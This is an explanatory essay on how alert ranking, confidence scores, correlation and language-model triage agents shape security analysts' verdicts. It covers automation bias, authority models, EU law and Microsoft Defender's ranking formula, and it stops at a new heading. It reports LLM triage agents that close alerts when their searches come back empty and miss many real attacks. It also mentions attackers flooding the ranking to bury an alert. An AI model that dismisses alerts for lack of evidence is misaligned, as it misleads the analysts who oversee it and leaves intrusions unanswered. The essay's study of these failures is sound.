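# How ranked alerts, confidence scores and machine-assembled attack stories shape analysts' decisions in security operations centres

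## What reaches an analyst's screen, and how

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and user accounts for attacks and responds to the ones it finds. Its analysts mostly rely on detection tools, which send an alert whenever activity matches a suspicious pattern. The analysts work out which alerts come from a real attack. In the first examination of an alert, called triage, an analyst either closes it or escalates it, passing it on for deeper investigation or a response.

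A good deal of other software now sits between the detection tool and the analyst. It drops some alerts, combines others, ranks the result and, increasingly, writes a summary of what happened. According to the SANS Institute's *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (2026), which drew on 444 responses, 79% of SOCs use AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% have built them into a defined workflow. Analysts still sign off on the verdict, but it is less clear whether they reach it themselves.

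Most descriptions of a SOC sort analysts into three tiers. In the survey by Ndichu, Ban and colleagues (2026), *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers*, tier 1 does triage, tier 2 investigates incidents, and tier 3 does forensic work and hunts for threats. Casoria, Araldo and colleagues (2026) note in *From Hype to ROI* that no formal standard prescribes these tiers, which are a convention of practitioner literature, vendors' documents and job descriptions. In the version they adopt, tier 1 analysts follow written playbooks and have up to two years' experience, while tier 3 analysts have six or more, so the first person to read an alert is usually among the least experienced in the team.

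### From a log record to a verdict

In a hypothetical case, someone signs in to a company's network at 02:47 on a Tuesday with an administrator's account, from a country where that administrator has never worked. Eleven minutes later, a script starts on a file server under the same account. The user may be a thief with a stolen password, or the administrator, on holiday, running the monthly backup he forgot to start before he left.

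Both events begin as log records. Ndichu and colleagues cite practitioner reports of large enterprises taking in tens to hundreds of billions of events a day. *SherAgent* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2026), a study of attack investigation at a large internet company, describes a record as a source, a target, a relationship between them and a time. The script's record has the remote session as its source, the program that runs scripts as its target, "launch" as the relationship and 02:58 as the time, but nothing that marks it as an attack.

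The records flow into a security information and event management system (SIEM), which stores them centrally for analysts to search and runs detection rules on them. A rule is a written pattern, such as "sign-in from a country new to this account" or "script started from a remote session". The person who writes the rule usually gives it a severity level too. Sigma, an open format for such rules, has five levels from informational to critical, as Uetz, Bönninghausen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* The level is the rule writer's judgement about a kind of event, made before the particular event happened. Here the sign-in raises a low-severity alert and the script a medium one.

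Some alerts are dropped at this stage, and others are never generated. A filter may suppress alerts that resemble past false alarms before anyone sees them. A maintainer tired of a noisy rule may add an exception to it. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026) points out that an exception changes the rule permanently, whereas triage deals only with the alerts the rule produces. If someone had exempted this administrator from the script rule last year, the second alert would not have been generated.

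The two alerts share an account and came eleven minutes apart, so correlation software joins them into one incident. According to Microsoft's documentation, its Defender portal adds an alert to an existing incident if it is sufficiently related to other alerts within a time frame, and opens a new incident if the alert is sufficiently unusual. The exact criteria are proprietary. The same logic names the incident, and the software later merges incidents that appear to have enough in common. An analyst who disagrees can move an alert to another incident, but every alert must belong to one.

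The incident then enters a queue. Defender uses a machine-learning model to give each incident a priority score from 0 to 100, based on severity, the importance of the affected machines, the rarity of the alert type and several other factors. According to Microsoft, scores above 85 appear in red and scores below 15 in grey, and the default view leaves out incidents of informational severity. If this incident scores 64 and eleven others score above 85, it appears in orange below the eleven red ones.

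At 04:20 a tier-1 analyst opens an incident. She sees a title, a score with the main reasons for it, and a short account: "Compromised administrator account used to run script on file server." Microsoft, announcing its own version in January 2026, promised analysts a narrative of "what happened, what it touched, and how it progressed". In this case, though, the logs show only a sign-in and a script, so "compromised" is an inference that the analyst has to test.

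To check the alert, the analyst can look for a change ticket, read the script, see whether the server contacted an unfamiliar address, or phone the administrator. According to the user study by Li and colleagues, this kind of work takes 10 to 20 minutes per high-severity alert. The analyst then records a verdict (benign, uncertain or malicious) and closes or escalates the alert.

If she escalates the holiday backup, a tier-2 colleague loses some time but discovers the mistake. If she closes a real intrusion, it may get no further review, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. Later alerts from the same intruder may not correct the mistake either, because Defender does not reopen resolved incidents and its automatic merging skips any incident that someone has closed.

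### Why most alerts are false

A false positive is an alert on harmless activity. A false negative is an attack that the detector missed or whose alert someone closed at triage. False positives vastly outnumber true positives in most SOCs, partly because of poor detection rules but mostly because attacks are rare. When nearly all activity is harmless, even a detector that rarely misjudges it can produce more false alerts than true ones.

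Suppose a system records 1,000,000 events, of which 100 are malicious, and a detector catches 99% of the malicious events but wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones.

| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious events | 99 | 1 | 100 |
| Harmless events | 9,999 | 989,901 | 999,900 |
| Total | 10,098 | 989,902 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 10,098 alerts, 99 are real. That is 0.98%, or about one in 102. (People quote both the 1% and the 99% as "the false positive rate", which causes endless confusion: the detector flags 1% of harmless events, and 99% of its alerts are false.) In general, if *p* is the share of events that are malicious, *d* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of harmless events that it flags, the share of alerts that are real is

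*pd* / (*pd* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

When *p* is tiny, the share of alerts that are real depends mainly on *f*. Raising *d* to 100% lifts that share only from 0.98% to 0.99%, while cutting *f* to 0.1% lifts it to 9%. For half of all alerts to be real, the detector could flag only about one harmless event in 10,000. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) applied this reasoning to security and concluded that the false alarm rate is the limiting factor for a detection system.

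Accuracy is a poor measure of triage. On the same figures, an analyst who closed all 10,098 alerts unread would be right 99% of the time but would miss every attack the detector had caught.

Practitioners also distinguish "benign triggers", which the table leaves out. These alerts correctly match a pattern, but the activity has a legitimate explanation in that organisation, as with the holiday backup. In *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic studied the views of 21 security practitioners and found that they attributed most so-called false positives to benign triggers. Since the explanation may be in a change ticket or somebody's memory, a sharper rule will not necessarily remove the alert, and someone who knows the organisation has to recognise the activity as legitimate.

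Measurements from a working SOC fit the arithmetic. In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues analysed 115 million network alerts raised between 2018 and 2022 at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. In the later part of that period the tools raised about 25,000 alerts a day. Successful attacks accounted for 0.01% of these, failed attempts for 27% and benign triggers for 49%; the researchers could not determine the cause of the rest. Automatic blocking dealt with 45%, which left some 13,764 alerts a day for a team of nine. If all nine worked an eight-hour shift every day and did nothing else, they would have about 19 seconds for each alert.

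The data come from one research institution with an unusually open network and stop in 2022, so the exact proportions will not carry over to a bank. The counts cover only network alerts, so they are a lower bound on the centre's total, and four of the eleven successful attacks in the period raised no network alert. One break-in in November 2021 set off 1,101 alerts, nearly all of the 1,114 that the paper ties to true attacks in those later months. Alerts come in bursts, so a tool that groups 1,101 of them into one row of a queue is a real help to the analyst.

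Other counts of daily alert volume vary so widely that a "typical" figure means little. Uetz and colleagues recorded 15,060 alerts from one open-source tool in one enterprise during a week that included a simulated attack. Prophet Security's *State of AI in the SOC 2026*, a vendor's survey, reports a median of roughly 100 a day and a mean near 1,000. The figures probably differ partly because some cover everything the tools emit and others only what is left after filtering.

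### What a language-model agent adds

Earlier triage software follows a fixed procedure. It may group or score alerts, but it does not search for missing evidence. An agent built on a large language model (a program trained on vast amounts of text to generate text, here with access to search tools) can. It starts from one alert, queries the SIEM for activity around the same time, reads the results and decides what to search for next. It then proposes closing or escalating the alert, with a written rationale. In the invented case, it might look up the account's earlier sign-ins, find that a similar script ran at the start of each month, and recommend closing. The analyst would then receive a completed investigation instead of an alert to investigate herself.

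The quality of such investigations depends heavily on how engineers organise the agent. Tsegai and colleagues gave five common designs the same 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, with a live SIEM to search and the correct answers hidden. The best design missed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst missed 70.2%. The traces showed that when an agent's searches for surrounding activity came back empty, it tended to treat that as grounds for closing the alert, even though a different search might have found something. In these investigations, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts.

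In a sixth design, the team's own, one component proposes a decision, another challenges it and a third judges between them, requiring stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. This design missed 3.1% of the attack alerts, but it sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs. The improvement is large, but the test conditions were favourable in two respects. Two rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts, so the result is little guide to how the design would handle subtler intrusions. Attacks also made up 18% of the sample, whereas Yang and colleagues found that they made up 0.01% of alerts at the supercomputing centre.

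### Order, certainty and account

Ranking, scoring and correlation are easy to confuse because one line on a screen may show the results of all three. Ranking orders the queue and so determines which incident the analyst opens next. It does not show how likely that incident is to be an attack, and on a quiet night the top item may well be harmless. A confidence score applies to a single classification, for example 0.8 that a script is malicious. If the scores are calibrated, 80% of the alerts with a score of 0.8 should prove malicious. Correlation joins alerts into an incident. It does not itself produce a rank or a probability, but it changes what is ranked and scored, since the software then ranks the incident instead of its separate parts. Defender's 0-to-100 figure is a priority, so 64 does not mean a 64% chance of an attack.

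A number can also determine whether an analyst sees the incident at all. Uetz and colleagues describe a common arrangement in which software adds up the risk for each machine or user and requests manual review only above a threshold, for instance when three different rules have fired within a day. The invented incident triggered only two rules, so it would have stayed below that threshold. Uetz and colleagues prefer to rank everything and have analysts work down the list until they run out of time, because thresholds set by hand usually produce too many reviews or too few.

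By 04:20, software has shaped the analyst's decision at three points: the order in which she meets the incident, the certainty assigned to it, and the account of what happened. In 2018, Spring and Illari's *Review of Human Decision-making during Incident Analysis* judged that monitoring was almost wholly automated but analysis was still almost wholly human-driven. It also found that professional standards gave plenty of advice on particular tasks but very little on how to prioritise them in limited time or how to interpret the results. Ranked queues and machine-written accounts supply that guidance, which may help to explain their appeal to a tier-1 analyst in the middle of a night shift.

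She can use them in two ways. She can author the verdict, drawing her own conclusion from the evidence while the holiday backup and the stolen password are both still possible explanations, or she can confirm the conclusion on the screen. Automation bias, the tendency to follow automated output and discount information that contradicts it, is one reason to expect her to confirm. She would then hold the formal locus of decision (her name on the verdict), while the functional locus (whatever in fact determined the outcome) would lie with the software. Confirming is not necessarily a failing, since nobody can author 13,764 verdicts a day, and there may be little point in trying where the software is reliable. But the ticket records a verdict, a name and a time in both cases, so a SOC's closure records cannot by themselves show whether its analysts are authoring verdicts or confirming them.

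## Theory: who decides when software prepares the decision

In the 1990s economists worked out how the person who formally makes a decision in a company can differ from the person who effectively makes it. Much of their theory also applies to an analyst and her software.

### Formal and real authority

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. It gives the example of company executives who can refuse their divisions' proposals but often rubber-stamp them. A boss can always overrule her subordinate, but she will accept his proposal if he knows much more than she does and has similar goals. In a SOC, the analyst has the boss's role and the software has the subordinate's.

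The model has a principal, who holds formal authority, and an agent, who looks into several possible projects and recommends one. Each tries to learn what the projects are worth. The principal succeeds with probability *E* and the agent with probability *e*, and whoever fails learns nothing. An informed principal picks the project she likes best. An uninformed one accepts the agent's recommendation, for fear of picking something worse. The agent's choice therefore prevails when he is informed and she is not, which has probability

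(1 − *E*)*e*.

Suppose an analyst signs off on every incident but works out for herself what happened in only one in ten, while the software reaches an answer in nine out of ten. Then *E* = 0.1, *e* = 0.9, and the probability that she adopts the software's answer is (1 − *E*)*e* = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. She makes her own choice in another 10% of incidents, and in the remaining 9% neither has an answer.

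Real authority is different from error. Aghion and Tirole use a parameter α for how well the two parties' preferences match, which in the simplest version is the probability that the agent's favourite project is also the principal's. If α = 0.91, an informed analyst would have chosen differently in 9% of the 81 verdicts in 100 that the software decides, or about seven. The software also decides the other 74, but she would agree with them.

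The model also shows why counting overrides is a poor way to find out who decides. An analyst overrules the software only when both have an answer and the answers differ, which has probability *Ee*(1 − α). Compare two invented SOCs in which the software reaches an answer equally often:

| | Analyst rarely investigates | Analyst usually investigates |
|---|---|---|
| *E* (analyst informed) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
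| *e* (software informed) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| α (match) | 0.91 | 0.99 |
| Overrides per 10,000 incidents | 81 | 81 |
| Software's choice prevails, per 10,000 | 8,100 | 900 |
| Of these, verdicts an informed analyst would reject | 729 | 9 |

The override rates are identical, but the number of bad verdicts the analyst misses differs by a factor of 81. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting overrulings as one measure of real authority, with a correction for subordinates who withhold proposals they expect to be overruled. Software produces its verdicts whether or not they are likely to be overruled, but the count still doesn't separate how often the analyst checks from how often the software is right.

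Overload lowers *E*. A principal who oversees too many activities has little time to learn about each, so she loses effective control and endorses many poor projects. The 19 seconds per alert at Yang and colleagues' supercomputing centre are not enough to learn much about each one.

Urgency has a similar effect. In another version of the model, the principal starts investigating only when the proposal arrives, and she can stop at any point and accept it. Searching delays the benefit and becomes less productive as it goes on. If we ignore the discounting of future gains, she accepts without checking at all when

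α / (1 − α) ≥ *hT*,

where *h* is the rate at which a search initially turns up the answer and *T* is the time over which the decision keeps its value. Say that *h* is 0.1 per minute and the recommendations are right 80% of the time, so that the left side is 4. With an hour in hand the right side is 6, and she checks for a while. With 20 minutes it is 2, and she accepts at once. If the software improves until it is right 90% of the time, the left side rises to 9 and she stops checking even when she has the full hour. She has not become lazy. Given these costs, accepting is the sensible thing to do.

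Aghion and Tirole note that outside examiners who first become involved when a thesis arrives usually have to accept it. An analyst who first sees an incident at 04:20, with the software's account of it already on the screen, is in much the same position.

### Where the analogy fails

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the agent has private benefits, such as better career prospects or less work, that pull him away from the principal's preferred project. A classifier in the agent's role has no such interests, so for a SOC, α is better read as accuracy, meaning agreement with what an informed analyst would conclude. The people behind the software do have interests. The vendor may want impressive figures, and a manager may set a threshold to keep the queue short.

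Because of this difference, one of the model's more surprising results does not apply to a SOC. Aghion and Tirole conclude that an optimal firm always runs somewhat overloaded, because a human agent searches harder when he expects his boss to interfere less. A triage tool does not search harder when the analyst is busy, so an overloaded SOC loses control without gaining initiative.

SOC tools also differ from the model's agent when they lack information. An agent who has learned nothing prefers to admit it and recommend doing nothing, which in the model harms nobody. A scoring tool typically returns a number even when it has little evidence, and the language-model agents that Tsegai and colleagues tested tended to treat empty searches as grounds for closing an alert. Closing an alert is the SOC's version of doing nothing, and it can be very damaging when the alert is real.

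Finally, the formula treats *E* and *e* as independent, but an analyst learns much of what she knows from the software's screen. A persuasive wrong account can lower her chance of finding the right one. The figure of 0.81 illustrates a mechanism and is not an estimate for any actual SOC.

The model's distinction between hard and soft information still applies. The other party can verify hard information at once but has to take soft information on trust. A confidence score is soft, while a link to the original log record is much closer to hard. In one variant of the model, an uninformed principal keeps some real power because she can refuse to approve anything until the agent produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. A SOC could likewise forbid anyone to close an alert without a record that rules out an intrusion, such as the change ticket for the holiday backup.

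### Four stages of preparation

The authority model treats the software's contribution as a single recommendation. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, break it up further. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four stages, and designers can automate each to a different degree.

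| Stage | Question in a SOC | Typical software |
|---|---|---|
| Information acquisition | Which records and alerts does the analyst notice? | Filtering, ranking |
| Information analysis | What do they mean together? | Correlation, confidence scores, causal stories |
| Decision selection | Close or escalate? | Escalation thresholds, recommended verdicts |
| Action implementation | Who carries it out? | Automatic closing, locking an account |

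Ranking looks like the mildest of these as long as analysts have time to reach the bottom of the list. Parasuraman and colleagues treat a priority list as a moderate level of automation and a filter as a higher one, because a filter hides the raw data while a list keeps the whole queue available. With thousands of alerts and nine analysts, an incident at rank 3,000 is effectively hidden too.

Correlation and confidence scores belong to analysis, because both condense several inputs into something simpler. But a score can move to a different stage without any change to the software. An analyst who reads "0.79" and makes up her own mind is using the score as information. If her manager sets an escalation threshold of 0.8, the same score closes the alert, and the manager made that decision when setting the threshold. Hill (2026), in *Judgement in the Age of Jev*, an unreviewed research agenda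 prompted by a vendor's scoring model, argues that thresholds and the routing of exceptions change who decides in practice in this way.

Hill's terms help describe the later stages. Prediction estimates what is true or will happen, and evaluation measures a case against a criterion. Judgement settles which grounds matter and what to conclude from them. Authorisation commits the organisation to act. Triage software predicts and evaluates, and the analyst authorises. The risk is that nobody judges, because the software's output and the analyst's authorisation both look as though they already contain a judgement.

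Parasuraman and colleagues set out ten levels of automation for decision selection. At the lowest level, the computer offers no help. At higher levels it lists all the alternatives, then only a few, then suggests one, then carries out its suggestion if the person approves. Above that, it acts unless someone vetoes the action in time, and at the top it acts alone and ignores the person. A "close as benign" button sits around the middle of the scale. The analyst is free to refuse, but the screen no longer shows "stolen password" and "holiday backup" as two explanations to choose between.

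Parasuraman and colleagues stress that automation changes human work rather than simply replacing part of it. When software gives an analyst a finished account, she no longer assembles the evidence and tries to explain it herself. She looks for faults in the software's explanation, which is a different skill and one that people are rather bad at.

### Automation bias and complacency

In *Human Decision Makers and Automated Decision Aids* (1996), the psychologists Mosier and Skitka described automation bias as the use of automated cues in place of vigilant searching and thinking. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite contrary evidence, and errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the aid did not flag it.

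The labels "commission" and "omission" can mislead in a SOC. Suppose the software recommends closing an alert about a real intrusion, and the analyst closes it although the log shows the file server contacting an unknown address. This is an error of commission because she followed bad advice, even though the result is that no one responds to the intrusion. It would be an error of omission if the contact had raised no alert and she had never looked for it.

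Complacency is a failure to monitor. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the empirical studies and found that it occurs under multiple-task load, when other work competes with the automated task for the operator's attention. A complacent analyst does not open the contradicting log record, whereas an analyst with automation bias might open it and explain it away. In practice the two overlap, and Parasuraman and Manzey give attention a central role in both. They found both in experts and novices, and concluded that practice does not eliminate complacency and that training and instructions do not prevent automation bias.

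Researchers distinguish automation bias from complacency in different ways. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues link wrong advice to automation bias and missing advice to complacency, so an error that Mosier and Skitka would call automation bias can count as complacency under their definition. When a study reports "automation bias", it therefore helps to check whether the software gave wrong advice or none. The two problems also need different remedies. Showing contrary evidence next to a recommendation may help against wrong advice, but it does nothing about an attack that raised no alert, which someone has to look for.

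Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) conclude in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* that the size of the effect appears to vary with the task, the interface and the person's accountability. In one experiment they cite, people corrected fewer of the machine's mistakes when correcting took extra effort. This is a concern for anyone designing a ticket form on which analysts can agree with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree.

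Deference to software becomes bias when an analyst relies on it more than its record justifies, or discounts contrary evidence that she has seen. An analyst who sensibly accepts usually accurate advice will sometimes be wrong without being biased. Walton (2026), in *The Decision No One Authored*, an unreviewed philosophical preprint, argues that a good track record makes deference rational but also stops people feeling the need to check, even in the rare case where checking would have mattered. He compares this with the lead-up to the Challenger space shuttle disaster, when each safe return of a component that had performed outside its tested limits seemed to confirm that the limits were safe to exceed.

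### Who takes the blame

Elish, an anthropologist, argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that blame for a failure in a highly automated system tends to fall on the nearest human operator, even if real authority has moved to the software. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She suggests that the operator similarly absorbs moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology's reputation. Her cases include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and the loss of Air France flight 447 in 2009. Public accounts of both focused on the operators' errors, although the machinery had shaped what they could see and do.

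In Aghion and Tirole's terms, blame falls on the person with formal authority, even when that person lacks control. A tier-1 analyst who dismisses a real intrusion on the software's recommendation is easy to identify afterwards, and accounts of breaches sometimes name the staff who missed the alerts. Elish's argument rests on a handful of case histories, so it explains how such blame arises but not how common it is. Operators also make real mistakes. When a screen has misled an analyst, it is still worth asking what she could have checked in the time she had, because sometimes she could have checked quite a lot.

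Aghion and Tirole report a more lenient view from legal scholarship, that liability should take account of the features of an organisation that affect real authority. On this view, a director who oversees few activities should bear more responsibility, because she could have known what was going on. By the same reasoning, an analyst with 19 seconds per alert would bear less responsibility than one with 20 minutes.

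Walton goes further than Elish. He argues that even when an organisation can name the responsible person, and she had real power to override the system, she may never have exercised the judgement it holds her responsible for. His example is a recruiter who receives a ranked shortlist of "high performers" and never examines how the software defines one. In his account, someone has to author five things: the ends the system serves, the standards for its output, the verification, the decision to act on the output, and the final form that somebody answers for. Where nobody does, responsibility settles "on whoever is least able to refuse it".

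A junior analyst on a night shift fits that description rather well. But Walton's standard is too demanding for triage, because tier-1 analysts did not choose what counts as malicious even when they worked from paper checklists. A more modest standard is whether the analyst authored the particular verdict, even if other people set the criteria behind it when they wrote the playbook and set the thresholds.

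### Where the law draws the line

In *SCHUFA Holding* (case C-634/21, 7 December 2023), the EU Court of Justice looked beyond who had formally made the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to meet their payments and supplies the scores to lenders. After a lender refused someone a loan, SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied a score and that the lender had made the decision.

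The dispute was about Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation, which restricts decisions based solely on automated processing if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. The Court held that producing the score was itself such a decision where the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, banks almost always refused a loan to applicants with poor scores. The judges also reasoned that ruling otherwise would leave a gap in protection. SCHUFA would not have to explain the decision to the applicant because it had officially made none, and the lender could not explain it because it did not know how the score was produced.

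This is close to a legal doctrine of functional locus, although the Court did not quantify "strongly". It applies to little of a SOC's work, because Article 22 protects people and most alerts concern files, machines and network traffic. It might cover a score that marks an employee as an insider threat if the employer drew strongly on the score to suspend her. Locking her account for an hour probably would not have a serious enough effect.

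The EU AI Act of 2024 is instead meant to make human oversight work. Under Article 14, providers must design high-risk AI systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Those people must also be able to remain aware of the tendency to over-rely on the output. The legislators call this tendency automation bias and single out systems that supply recommendations for people to decide on. However, awareness may be the weakest of the available remedies, given Parasuraman and Manzey's conclusion about training and instructions.

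The point does not affect most SOC tools, because they are not high-risk systems under the Act. Annex III, which lists high-risk uses, includes safety components of critical infrastructure, but under Recital 55 components intended solely for cybersecurity, such as a triage tool at an electricity company, should not qualify. Recitals guide the interpretation of a law and are not binding, but this one leaves little doubt. A tool that monitors and evaluates employees' behaviour might still qualify as high-risk under the annex's employment heading.

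Article 6(3) also exempts some systems that would otherwise be on the list, including those that perform only a preparatory task, provided that they pose no significant risk of harm and do not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people. So under the Act, as in the *SCHUFA* judgment, the legal status of a preparatory step depends on how much it influences the decision.

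The high-risk duties have not started to apply either. Most were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law moved them to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety law. An ordinary SOC that wants the protections of Article 14 will have to adopt them voluntarily.

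### Instruments and junior colleagues

It is fair to object that people have always based decisions on what others prepared. A doctor who relies on a thermometer still makes the diagnosis, and a senior analyst signs off an investigation that a junior one carried out. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, recounts how the computing pioneer J.C.R. Licklider planned in 1960 for computers to do the routine work that prepares the way for decisions, while people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, determine the criteria and perform the evaluations.

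Much of the objection is right. Aghion and Tirole modelled human subordinates, so a senior analyst who signs a junior's report unread gives up real authority just as surely as one who clicks "accept". Software that only fetches records does not reduce the analyst's authorship, and may well restore some by leaving more time to think.

A SOC can depart from Licklider's division of labour. A doctor reads a thermometer and then forms a hypothesis, but an incident titled "Compromised administrator account used to run script on file server" already states one, and the score next to it is an evaluation. By 04:20, software has done two of the four tasks that Licklider reserved for people.

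Software can also repeat a mistake more widely than a junior colleague would. A badly set threshold makes the same mistake on every similar alert, on every shift, until someone notices, whereas if a tired junior gets one ticket wrong, the next person on shift may not repeat the mistake. Adding more software may not help, because it may make the same mistakes. Hill cites a study of nine leading language models used as judges, which found that their combined opinions on the tested tasks carried about as much information as two independent votes.

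The objection does not remove the problem, but it does show that help from a machine is not always a loss of human judgement. Any test of who made a decision should give the same answer whether a program or a trainee prepared it.

### Testing for authorship

One sign of who decides is who set the options. The menu of "benign, uncertain or malicious" is usually fixed, so the options that matter are the possible explanations. An analyst whose screen offered only a compromised account may also have considered a holiday backup. Her notes might show this if they mention an explanation that the software had not proposed. If they mention none, that is weaker evidence that she considered none, since people in a hurry do not write down everything they think.

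It also matters who gathered the evidence. Search logs can show whether the analyst opened records beyond those the software had linked, and whether she did so before recording her verdict. They would miss other ways of gathering evidence, such as phoning the administrator. The purpose of her searches matters too. An analyst who searches ten times for further signs of a stolen password is still working within the software's hypothesis, when one look at the change calendar could have overturned it.

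The most direct test is whether she would have reached a different verdict without the machine's. An experiment can answer that, and the authority model shows how. Take old incidents whose true explanation is known. Give every analyst the same records, but tell half of them that the software recommends escalating and the other half that it recommends closing. Analysts who work out the answer will give the same verdict either way. If those who do not simply follow the recommendation, the gap between the two groups' escalation rates is

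1 − *E*.

When *E* = 0.1 and the intrusion is real, all analysts told "escalate" do so, but only 10% of those told "close" escalate, a gap of 0.9. This experiment would distinguish the two invented SOCs, which the override count could not, because the gap would be 0.9 in one and 0.1 in the other. Real analysts sometimes distrust advice they cannot check, so in practice the gap measures how much verdicts depend on the recommendation, the quantity that matters for the functional locus.

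Deliberately false advice does not belong in a live queue, but a SOC could use it in training. Bengio and colleagues mention "reliance drills", in which an organisation periodically monitors its staff for over-reliance on AI. Changing the recommended verdict tests only the effect of the verdict, because the software has still grouped the records and put the incident at the top of the list. The experimenter would have to give some analysts the separate alerts to test the effect of correlation, and a reordered queue to test the effect of ranking.

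These tests can disagree. Suppose the software describes the 02:47 incident as a likely monthly backup, and the analyst clicks "close" without opening anything. On her own, she would have found the change ticket in five minutes and closed the incident anyway. The software did not change the verdict, but it supplied both the explanation and the evidence, so she only confirmed its conclusion. If an intruder had used the administrator's password on the usual backup night, she might have closed that incident the same way.

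## Usage logs: how a ranked queue directs attention

A SOC's software can log which incidents analysts open and how they sort the queue. These logs cover far more working sessions than an experiment could, and they show analysts doing their real jobs. But they don't record why an analyst did something, so one click can have several explanations.

*Adaptive Incident Prioritization for Security Operations at Scale* (Freitas, Gharib and Magenheim, 2026) explains the formula that orders the incident queue in Microsoft's Defender portal and reports how customers' analysts have used the queue. All three authors work for Microsoft, and the results are the company's own measurements.

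### How the formula ranks an incident

Gharib (2026), in *Introducing AI-powered incident prioritization in Microsoft Defender*, compares Defender's ranking of incidents to ranking search results. The ranking adapts BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by how often the words of a query appear in it and how rare those words are in other documents. An incident queue has no query, so Defender scores each incident on all of its contents. Microsoft describes the ranking as machine learning, though it is simpler than that term may suggest.

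By this point, correlation software has joined the alerts into incidents. The ranking software turns each incident into a list of components. Some describe the detection, such as the rule that fired and its severity. Others describe the threat, such as a technique from MITRE ATT&CK (a public catalogue of attackers' methods), or what is at risk, such as a server that manages the whole network's accounts. The software counts repeats, so five alerts from one rule give that rule's component a frequency of five.

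Each distinct component contributes

*prior* × *rarity* × *saturated frequency*,

and the incident's score is the sum of these contributions. The prior is a multiplier, normally 1, that Microsoft's researchers can change. Rarity is

ln((*N* + 1) / (*n* + 1)),

where *N* is the number of incidents across customers in the past 30 days and *n* is the number that contain the component. Saturated frequency is

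*f*(*k*₁ + 1) / (*f* + *k*₁(1 − *b* + *bm*)),

where *f* is how often the component occurs in this incident and *m* is the incident's length (its total count of components) divided by the average length. The setting *k*₁ controls how soon repeats stop adding much, and *b* controls how strongly the formula marks down long incidents. Microsoft uses *k*₁ = 2 and *b* = 0.5, so for an incident of average length the expression reduces to 3*f* / (*f* + 2).

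Take two components in such an incident, both with a prior of 1:

| | Rare component | Common component |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents containing it, out of 1,000,000 | 100 | 100,000 |
| Times it occurs in this incident | 1 | 5 |
| Rarity | 9.20 | 2.30 |
| Saturated frequency | 1.00 | 2.14 |
| Contribution to the score | 9.2 | 4.9 |

In an incident of average length, the saturated frequency never reaches 3, so the common component contributes less than 6.9 however often it repeats. That is less than the rare component contributes by appearing once. The rare component would contribute 11.0 in an incident half the average length and 6.9 in one twice the average. The invented 02:47 incident would need several more contributions of this size to reach its score of 64.

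Before scoring, the software also keeps only the three rarest components of each type from any one alert. Without this limit, an over-labelled alert could push its incident to the top of the queue. Most alerts have no more than three ATT&CK techniques attached, but Freitas and colleagues found some with as many as 94.

The sum can exceed 100. The portal displays at most 100 but sorts by the full score, so two incidents that both show 100 may have very different full scores. Because the score measures priority, a real attack can rank low if it threatens little, as Freitas and colleagues explain. The formula does not use analysts' verdicts, and its daily training only counts components. One advantage is that it does not learn to give low scores to whatever analysts neglected in the past.

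However, the formula measures rarity among Microsoft's customers in a region, which may differ from rarity in the organisation that owns the queue. If a company's monthly backup sets off a rule that hardly ever fires elsewhere, the formula will rank the backup highly every month, and the analyst will have to recognise it as harmless each time.

### Who sets the priorities

Rare components are not always urgent, so Microsoft's security researchers can adjust the count by hand, setting a component's prior anywhere from 0.1 to 2. They mostly lower priors, particularly for customers' own rules and other companies' products, which may attach unusual technique labels to harmless alerts. A prior of 0.1 would cut the rare component's contribution from 9.2 to 0.9, below the common component's 4.9. Microsoft keeps the table of priors secret because it contains proprietary knowledge.

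Customers cannot change the priors. Freitas and colleagues built and tested a system that let analysts ask to see a component more or less often. Six requests in the same direction would double or halve its weight, the maximum change, so customers could raise the effect of a 0.1 prior only to 0.2. Microsoft has not enabled the system, so a hospital and a bank get the same weights even if they fear different attacks.

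The portal shows the analyst which factors contributed most to a score. These factors are actual terms of the sum, so the explanation is faithful to the formula, unlike many explanations of machine-learning models. But the list contains only the largest terms, so a component whose prior the researchers have cut to a tenth will rarely appear. An analyst can therefore see why an incident rose in the queue, but will seldom see which components Microsoft chose to down-weight.

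Freitas and colleagues mention that attackers might also try to influence the ranking by flooding the system with a component to make it look common. In the example above, raising the number of incidents with the rare component from 100 to 10,000 would halve its rarity from 9.2 to 4.6. Microsoft monitors for such sudden shifts and can return to an earlier version of the model.

### Agreement with experts

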